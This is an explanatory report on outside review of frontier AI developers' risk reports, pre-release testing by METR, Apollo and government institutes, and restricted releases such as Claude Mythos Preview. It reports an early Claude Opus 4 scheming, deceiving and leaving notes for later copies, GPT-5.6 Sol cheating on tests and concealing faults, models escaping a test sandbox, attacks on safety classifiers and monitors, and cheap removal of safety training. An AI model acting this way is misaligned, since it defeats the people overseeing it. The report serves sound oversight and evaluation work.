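In its 186-page August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It also disclosed a gap in its protections and the existence of Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5 and which it does not plan to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months and led Anthropic to downgrade a verdict it had published in February. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026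 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the verdict concerned known chemical and biological weapons, and that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. The February report had therefore given too favourable a picture, apparently without intent to mislead.

An outside reviewer might catch such errors. The main one so far is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests frontier models. It first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, as a trial of outside scrutiny. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic (2025) explained that it had removed text that was commercially sensitive or could help people misuse its models, and it asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR warned at the time that this kind of review would not withstand a developer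 trying to game it.

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit serious sabotage (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR found the evidence generally clear but asked for more analysis in places. It agreed that the risk was low but worried that the model may have recognized when it was being tested, which would weaken the alignment results.

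METR's next review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was much more critical. In February Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had saturated the relevant tests, so the argument relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the survey's size and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, and accepted it only because of evidence that had emerged since the launch, including METR's own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, but the review came out in May, three months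 after Opus 4.6 had gone on sale, which was too late to affect the launch.

METR's access has varied a lot from one review to the next. For their short October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it removed nothing.

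METR saw far more for two assessments published on 5 November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August to late October Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and let it interview researchers. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It did see the private version of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but "less than two" leaves out the possibility that Anthropic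 might already be at its own threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could not publish most of the evidence for that conclusion. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, since details of how a laboratory doubled its pace would be useful to a rival, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. Most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the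 true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that the review may have had some influence. But Anthropic had the underlying data all along, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

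### Late and missing system cards

Developers have often published their reports late, so people could use a model before they could read the developer's account of its risks. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card that August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a model card (its name for a similar document). xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and published no system card for it, because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier.

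By 2026 Anthropic was publishing some reports on models that the public could not use. Mythos Preview was the first model for which it wrote a system card without offering general access, and the August Risk Report discussed Model 2, which will stay inside the company. Some system cards also include findings from outsiders. The September card for Mythos 5.1 includes a summary by METR (2026), which had ten business days to run a few tests. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

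More disclosure has not removed the delay. The August report described models as they had been a month earlier. Mowshowitz thought a one-month lag was acceptable a year before but too long at the current pace. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report, but had not done so by the time the report came out.

### Does the prospect of publication change anything?

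A sceptic would argue that a red-team report binds nobody unless a rule attaches a consequence to its findings. Without such a rule, a company could publish an alarming result and launch the model the same day. METR's May review fits this view, because METR judged the evidence inadequate and the main result was a better document.

Even a rule may not help much if the company can reword it. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading, the model and many others already gave "significant help" to teams of the kind described in its threshold for novel weapons, simply by making them more productive. It argued that the threshold was meant for much greater help, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the wording, which it had done by August. The new wording may well be better, since a threshold that every useful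 model crosses serves no purpose. But the finding changed the rule without affecting the release. Mowshowitz now takes such policies seriously but not literally. He expects companies to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold covers it.

Defenders of reporting reply that the expectation of publication changes what a company does before the report appears. A company that knows it must describe its tests in public has a reason to run better ones and to fix whatever it would be embarrassed to defend. Outsiders would see little of this, because the worst version of the model would never launch. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the Risk Reports but changed his mind after Anthropic revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose.

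The evidence so far slightly favours the sceptics. Expecting to publish a report in February did not lead Anthropic to notice that its filters were off for millions of contractor conversations. That expectation should also put less pressure on a company that controls the redactions. And when Amodei explained Anthropic's delays in November, he cited weak classifiers and doubts about alignment and security, not having to report them. Expecting to publish could still have a less visible effect on how carefully staff test and document their work.

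Dated internal records would best settle the question, because they would show what the company planned to launch before a red team reported, what it changed afterwards, and whether anyone mentioned the coming system card when arguing for the change. Researchers could also compare models that a developer expects to report on with models that it considers exempt, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. If expecting to publish makes developers more careful, the first group should get more thorough tests and more fixes before launch, even after allowing for differences in capability. Similarly, a company that starts to cover internal models in its reports should tighten its precautions around those models before the first report appears.

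Mythos Preview doesn't settle whether red-team reports shape release decisions, because a company worried about attacks on the world's software might have withheld the model even if it had never planned to publish anything. It would be more telling to see what a company does when its model has a troubling but less dramatic fault, no rule forbids release, and a competitor is about to launch. Anthropic has already given METR internal training metrics and interviews with its researchers, so METR could reasonably ask for the launch plans too.

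## What can outsiders invited to test a model early change?

METR could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report only because Anthropic gave it access. Non-profits and research firms generally have no right to examine an unreleased model, so the developer decides whom to invite to test it, what to show them and how long they get.

### Who gets invited, and on what terms

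Developers invite government institutes, such as CAISSI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and independent groups that study dangerous behaviour, such as METR and Apollo Research. They also invite specialists in a single field, such as SecureBio in biology, and individual experts. OpenAI started recruiting individuals to attack GPT-4 about seven months before its launch, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Some outside testers have ties to the developer. More than 70 experts from the AI Red Team at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, tested GPT-5.

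Testers may see more of a model than the customers in a limited release, who get the finished product with its safeguards. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026) tested both the final form of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), and OpenAI updated its answers to an earlier questionnaire about risk. METR published its summary on 26 June. R&D World reports that OpenAI began supplying the model to its first customers, a group of "trusted partners", on the same day.

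Testers have to keep developers' secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which developer it comes from, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions are reasonable, because testers are targets for attackers. In a security update in August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that testers also have secrets of their own. If a developer learns the questions in a private test, the test may stop being a fair measure of its models.

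Outside testers' right to publish varies most. OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential details, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even so, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

In its earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had more freedom. The companies could remove their own confidential information, but they had no right to approve the public report and saw a draft only a week before publication. However, any of them could have left silently before agreeing to disclose anything. This is a serious weakness, because readers would never know that a company had taken part and left because it disliked its results. METR also admits that it sometimes held back unflattering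 claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement.

For the November assessment of Anthropic, the company could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Readers can then judge how much they are taking on trust, without METR revealing the developer's secrets.

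### How long testers get

Miclchen's list shows how long testers had access to models, where developers or testers have disclosed it, and quotes system cards and METR's reports. Miclchen compiled the list with Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked the result. Many developers disclose no dates, so the listed cases may not be typical. The table gives a selection.

| Model | Launch | Tester | Documented time |
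|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, with first access four weeks before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | One week, including at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
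| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since three weeks contain 15 business days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks, and US Executive Order 14409 has a 30-day access window. Of the cases in the table, only GPT-5 came close to 20 business days.

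How much testers can learn in a week depends on the test. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that quick, automated tests give weaker evidence of real danger than red-teaming by experts or trials with human participants. Quick tests can show that a new model is no more capable than one the developer already considers safe, but they are little help with the most capable model yet, because there is nothing suitable to compare it with. Testers might then simulate an attack by asking one group of novices to carry out a series of laboratory steps with the model and another group to try without it. Recruiting the novices, running the sessions and analysing the results is hard to do in eight days.

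In June, METR (2026) chose a quick test of Claude Mythos 5, running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on what it could do. METR found no limit, because the model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tried. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

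Extra days would not solve every problem. METR often reports a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. Excluding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model had not reached the most serious threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework.

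### Government testers

In August 2024 the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The companies signed voluntarily, and the agreements gave the centre no power to stop a launch. UK AISI also depends on developers' cooperation.

Governments still have access to classified information that private testers usually lack. The Frontier Model Forum notes that outside assessment can be particularly useful in classified or highly specialised areas, where a developer may not have the data or expertise. For example, a company can't easily hire someone who is free to tell it whether its model would help build a nuclear weapon.

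UK AISI has argued for testing at intervals throughout a model's life instead of once before launch. Testers would retest when a model in training passed the previous state of the art, when the developer added a tool such as web search, or when outside research made an existing model more capable. The three working days of testing on Claude Opus 4.6 fell well short of this.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, cites two former officials who described a recent request that officials at CAISSI, the US centre within the Commerce Department, report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. There they would report to Michael Kratsios,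 who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months before.

Critics worry that the White House could politicise judgements about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or soften findings that the technology industry would dislike. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, and it would benefit from both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April a new director lost the job within days of being hired, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute now runs it too.

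The reporting line worries people more because the centre has stopped publishing its results, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Without published findings, outsiders cannot check whether an official weakened one. An official could also push for a harsher finding against a company that the administration disliked. Amodei has proposed that CAISSI decide when a pause in AI development is warranted, and its independence would matter far more if it had that power.

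### What early findings have changed

Perhaps the best-known warning from an invited tester came from Apollo Research in 2025, and Anthropic disclosed it in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised against deploying an early version of the model, either inside the company or to the public, because it schemed and deceived so often when deception served its goals. In some tests the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

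Anthropic did not release that version. It attributed much of the behaviour to a fault it had not yet fixed, which made the model too ready to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up. Anthropic concluded from its own tests, some similar to Apollo's, that the final model was much better, and launched it in May 2025.

Apollo's warning may have influenced the later training, but Anthropic had noticed similar problems in its own tests and might have fixed them anyway. No public evidence shows that the warning changed the launch date. Inviting testers early still had an advantage, because they examined a version that Anthropic could change. A warning about the finished model a week before launch would have been much harder to act on.

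Government testers have had clearer effects on safeguards. In September 2025 Anthropic described how CAISI and UK AISI had attacked prototypes of its weapons classifiers. One attack used false notes suggesting a human had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic patched the weakness. Another disguised harmful exchanges so thoroughly that Anthropic redesigned part of its protection. That month OpenAI reported that CAISI had found a way to take over a user's session with ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a person's behalf. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had received early access to learn how the product worked, but it found these flaws after the launch.

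Outsiders can also improve a developer's own tests. METR sent OpenAI recommendations on the experiments the company used to assess gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and later published the recommendations along with OpenAI's response.

In other cases the testers' doubts had no visible effect on the launch. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It declined to give any formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. METR failed to get a reliable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI still gave the model to its partners the same day.

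Neither tester had said the model was too dangerous to release, and METR thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models. A developer could reasonably go ahead with a release based on other evidence. But if inconclusive tests never delay a launch, a company loses little by giving testers too few days to reach a conclusion.

OpenAI may well have learned more from its other outside testers. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes its safeguard testing as the most intensive before any of its releases, and says it reproduces, fixes and retests jailbreaks as people report them. Reporting a jailbreak is probably the most reliable way for an outside tester to change a product. A jailbreak is specific, the developer can check it within hours, and a fix rarely threatens the launch date. Advice to delay a release is harder to verify and much more expensive to follow.

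### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before launch comes too late. It cites OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The problem arose at a much earlier stage of development than outsiders usually get to examine. Risks also depend on a company's habits and controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and nobody can test those by sending questions to a model.

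Models that recognise tests add to the problem. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, because monitoring that catches such faults would probably catch worse ones. METR would worry more if a later model showed far fewer faults, since the model might have improved or training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR concluded that testers can't tell which from an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

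Anthropic announced such an arrangement on 15 October 2026. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR was starting to receive "employee-like access", and the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. It wants evaluators who understand how tests go wrong and who hold no shares in the company.

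EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. But it can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis, and the team can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). This is a real change from the terms of METR's short October review, which Anthropic could have blocked altogether. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to those terms before the announcement and expected different ones in future.

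METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed gives some idea of what longer access allows. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work at about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, which is more than anyone could do in a week with a model and a list of questions.

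Outside testers can also find faults in a company's controls. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several weaknesses and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Because OpenAI uses the monitoring system every day, the findings were useful whether or not a launch was near.

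Irene Solaiman, who wrote about the gradient of release and is now head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that the quality of an evaluation depends on expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Apollo Research argues that outside reviews of training runs make sense only if they are standard practice among developers, because reviewers can then use their special expertise at many companies. Evaluators embedded at one company would also see more of it than of its rivals, and could end up publishing more criticism of it.

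### Should the host keep the decision?

All of these arrangements depend on the host. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, as it explains in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers give it free use of their models. It also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic therefore can't threaten METR's income, but it can stop inviting METR and could invite someone else, perhaps someone less demanding. METR would then lose access that its work depends on. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, finds that Apollo, METR and the US centre all lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests.

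There is still a good case for leaving the final decision with the developer. The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside assessments should complement internal safety work, not replace it, because a company's own teams know its systems far better. The Forum represents the developers, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but METR's experience partly supports the argument. A tester that gets results of 11 hours and 270 hours from the same set of runs has a weak basis for forbidding a launch. If outside testers could stop a release, companies would probably invite fewer of them and tell them less. METR also thinks it is useful to work out how outside evaluation should operate before adding the friction of formal oversight.

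These reasons justify the developer's control over release much better than its control over who tests the model and on what terms. A company could keep the final decision on release and still promise in advance to admit the same testers for every frontier model, give them at least 20 business days, and let them say publicly if that was not enough. It could also agree to answer their objections in writing before launch. Under those rules, Anthropic could still have released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February without an assessment from Apollo, but it would have had to explain why it wasn't waiting for one.

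## How do access restrictions work at release?

A developer with doubts about a model can release it with restrictions, either by limiting it to a few chosen users or by letting everyone use it but blocking certain requests. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both used such restrictions for models that were good at hacking. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

### Who may use the model, for what, and how much

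Restrictions on who may use a model begin with a check on the applicant. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out how security professionals can apply for versions of Claude that block fewer requests. There are three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware. Individuals can apply, but they need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.
- Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with the owner's permission. They must attest to background checks and other controls, and can enrol up to 75 users.
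- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

Location can also count against an applicant. According to an October version of *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic considers the legal environment an organisation works in and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

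Restrictions on what a model may be used for usually rely on classifiers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card sorts hacking-related requests into three groups. Some, such as requests to write a computer worm, almost never have a harmless purpose. Others, such as requests to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw), are sometimes legitimate but could do serious harm. The rest, such as requests to look for flaws, are mostly harmless. Anthropic planned to block the first group and most of the second for the general public. For approved users, it can use the classifiers to monitor requests without blocking them.

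A developer can also give customers the model's results without letting them prompt it. Since August, Anthropic's Claude Security product has run Claude Mythos 5 on code the customer owns and returned a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because a customer who only receives a patch cannot ask the model for an attack.

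Limits on quantity include caps on users, usage allowances and gradual widening of access. Many have more to do with computing capacity than safety. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra for it until it had enough capacity. A usage allowance would still slow down anyone who wanted to use the model to attack thousands of targets at once.

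All these restrictions take effect at the moment of release because the developer's servers apply them before the user gets an answer. People who are not on the list never get access to the model, so nobody has to catch them. If the developer instead enforces a rule later, it has to notice the breach after the user has the answer, by which time the attack program already exists. Access checks can also fail, for example if the developer approves the wrong applicant or a thief steals a password, but the developer then has to police only the people who got past the checks rather than everyone.

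Developers can keep checking users after granting them access. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that from 1 September 2026, individual members of OpenAI's programme needed a physical security key, and anyone without one went back to standard access. If an organisation in one of Anthropic's upper tiers enrols too many users through the developer console, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back under the limit.

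### Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking skills

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small team used it over the next six weeks to look for unknown flaws in real software. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. The researchers ran many copies at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs. A final copy then judged whether each suspected bug was real and worth reporting.

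One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It was in the code that tracks which pieces of a message have arrived. Because of a missing check, an attacker could send a number so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed. OpenBSD then treated the number as both below one limit and above another, tried to write to an invalid address, and crashed. An attacker could remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted a connection. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000.

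Mythos Preview improved most at exploiting flaws, which is harder than finding them. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Nearly all of these successes, however, used the same two flaws, and the test left out the sandbox, a barrier that normally keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws, and in another case it wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped the sandboxes.

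The model also reduced the skill an attacker would need. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked it one evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete, working exploit by the next morning. Outside testers found that it could finish a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, although the network was poorly defended.

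Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They point to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. People once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, but they are now a standard part of defence. In the short run, attackers could have the advantage, because a model can write an exploit in hours and a patch takes much longer to reach everyone. When Carlini and colleagues published their results, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

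### Project Glasswing

The public first heard of Mythos Preview through a leaked draft post, which Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* attributes to human error and a misconfigured website. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to members of a new programme, described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The eleven named partners were cloud and software companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), device and chip makers (Apple, Broadcom and Nvidia), network and security firms (Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

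Members could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their requests but did not block them, since defenders often need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw matters. It offered members up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

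According to Anthropic's system card, its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the limited release of Mythos Preview. None of the policy's thresholds covered hacking, and Anthropic had judged the risks they did cover to be low, so the policy allowed general release from the start. Anthropic chose to restrict access anyway, but it could have reversed that decision at any time without breaking a rule.

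On 2 June Anthropic expanded the group by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. For most of the new members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the Financial Times learned that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

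### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said the model's safeguards were robust enough. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that growing confidence in the safeguards was very much the reason for the timing. The last tests may have finished that week, but outsiders can't tell what changed between the two announcements.

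In Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation. When one flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that it had deliberately made the classifiers too strict so it could release the model sooner. *Behold Mythos!* adds that Fable 5 also gives worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI.

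Anthropic lifted Mythos 5's hacking safeguards for members of Project Glasswing. It planned a separate programme that would give biologists the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking safeguards on. Because these safeguards sit outside the model, Anthropic can choose them for each user without further training, and it can later withdraw an exemption.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos-class model | Treatment of hacking requests |
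|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations | Monitored, not blocked |
| 2 June | About 200 organisations, once the new ones met security requirements | Monitored, not blocked |
| 9 June | Anyone, as Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 answers |
| 21 August | Business customers, through Claude Security | Customers see scan results and cannot prompt the model |
| 6 October | Verified professionals, including individuals | Fewer blocks, depending on the tier |

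A US export-control order interrupted this sequence in June by forcing Anthropic to suspend both models for a time. Even so, within six months Anthropic went from limiting access to about 50 hand-picked organisations to accepting applications from individuals with a paid account and an identity document. The latest version, described in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is again the same model as its public counterpart, Fable 5.2.

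The split made the public's safety depend on Fable 5's classifiers. In April the public had no version of the model to attack, but since June anyone who can defeat those classifiers has been able to reach much the same abilities as Mythos 5. Before launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first look. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks entirely. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can notice them first, so it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days by default.

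### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February with automated identity checks for individuals, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI then added higher tiers for people who could show that they worked in cyber defence. SecurityBrief UK says access depends on a user's identity, track record and operational safeguards.

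Members of the higher tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reports that this model refuses fewer security requests and can analyse compiled software whose source code is not available. OpenAI also gave it to the US and UK government testers to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak Access and divides it into Blue and Red tiers.

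Both companies therefore ended up with tiers, identity checks and stronger account security. OpenAI started with automated identity checks, which can admit thousands of people quickly but show only who they are. Because a criminal can have a valid passport, OpenAI asked for more evidence at each tier. Anthropic's hand-picked list was safer in that respect, but it left out nearly all of the world's defenders, so Anthropic opened applications.

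### Why open weights allow only one decision

Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses all control over each downloaded copy, including the ability to set usage limits or withdraw it. Moonshot AI permanently gave up that control when it published the weights of Kimi K3.

Users can also leave out the classifiers and retrain the model until it stops refusing, and the retraining can be cheap. Toh and Jain cite experiments on Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open-weight model. One team undid the safety training of the largest version for less than $200 of computing, and another used only about a hundred examples. These results are old, and the cost for a current model may be quite different. But both teams used ordinary further training, which anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do.

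Researchers have also removed the safeguards from a model hosted by its provider, using a service that lets customers adapt the model. The provider can notice such an attempt and withdraw the altered model. With open weights, people can change a copy, share it and change it again, and the developer may never find out. A safety test of the original model is then weak evidence about the versions in use.

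An open-weight developer has to make its choices before it publishes. It can wait, publish a weaker model, or host the model itself for a while first. It can also try to remove the model's protections and assess it without them, which seems the most realistic test. Toh and Jain would go further and have regulators sort models into three tiers, allowing open weights for the least capable models and prohibiting them for those at the frontier. They accept that open weights have benefits, such as independent audits and less dependence on a few companies. A US government review in 2024 concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. That was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it is weak support for publishing a model that can write a working exploit overnight.

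### Unequal access and other objections

The most obvious complaint about limited release is unfairness. Project Glasswing's first named partners included several of the world's richest companies, which received a powerful tool and free usage months before smaller firms got access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. A security company left out had to compete with rivals that could find flaws much faster.

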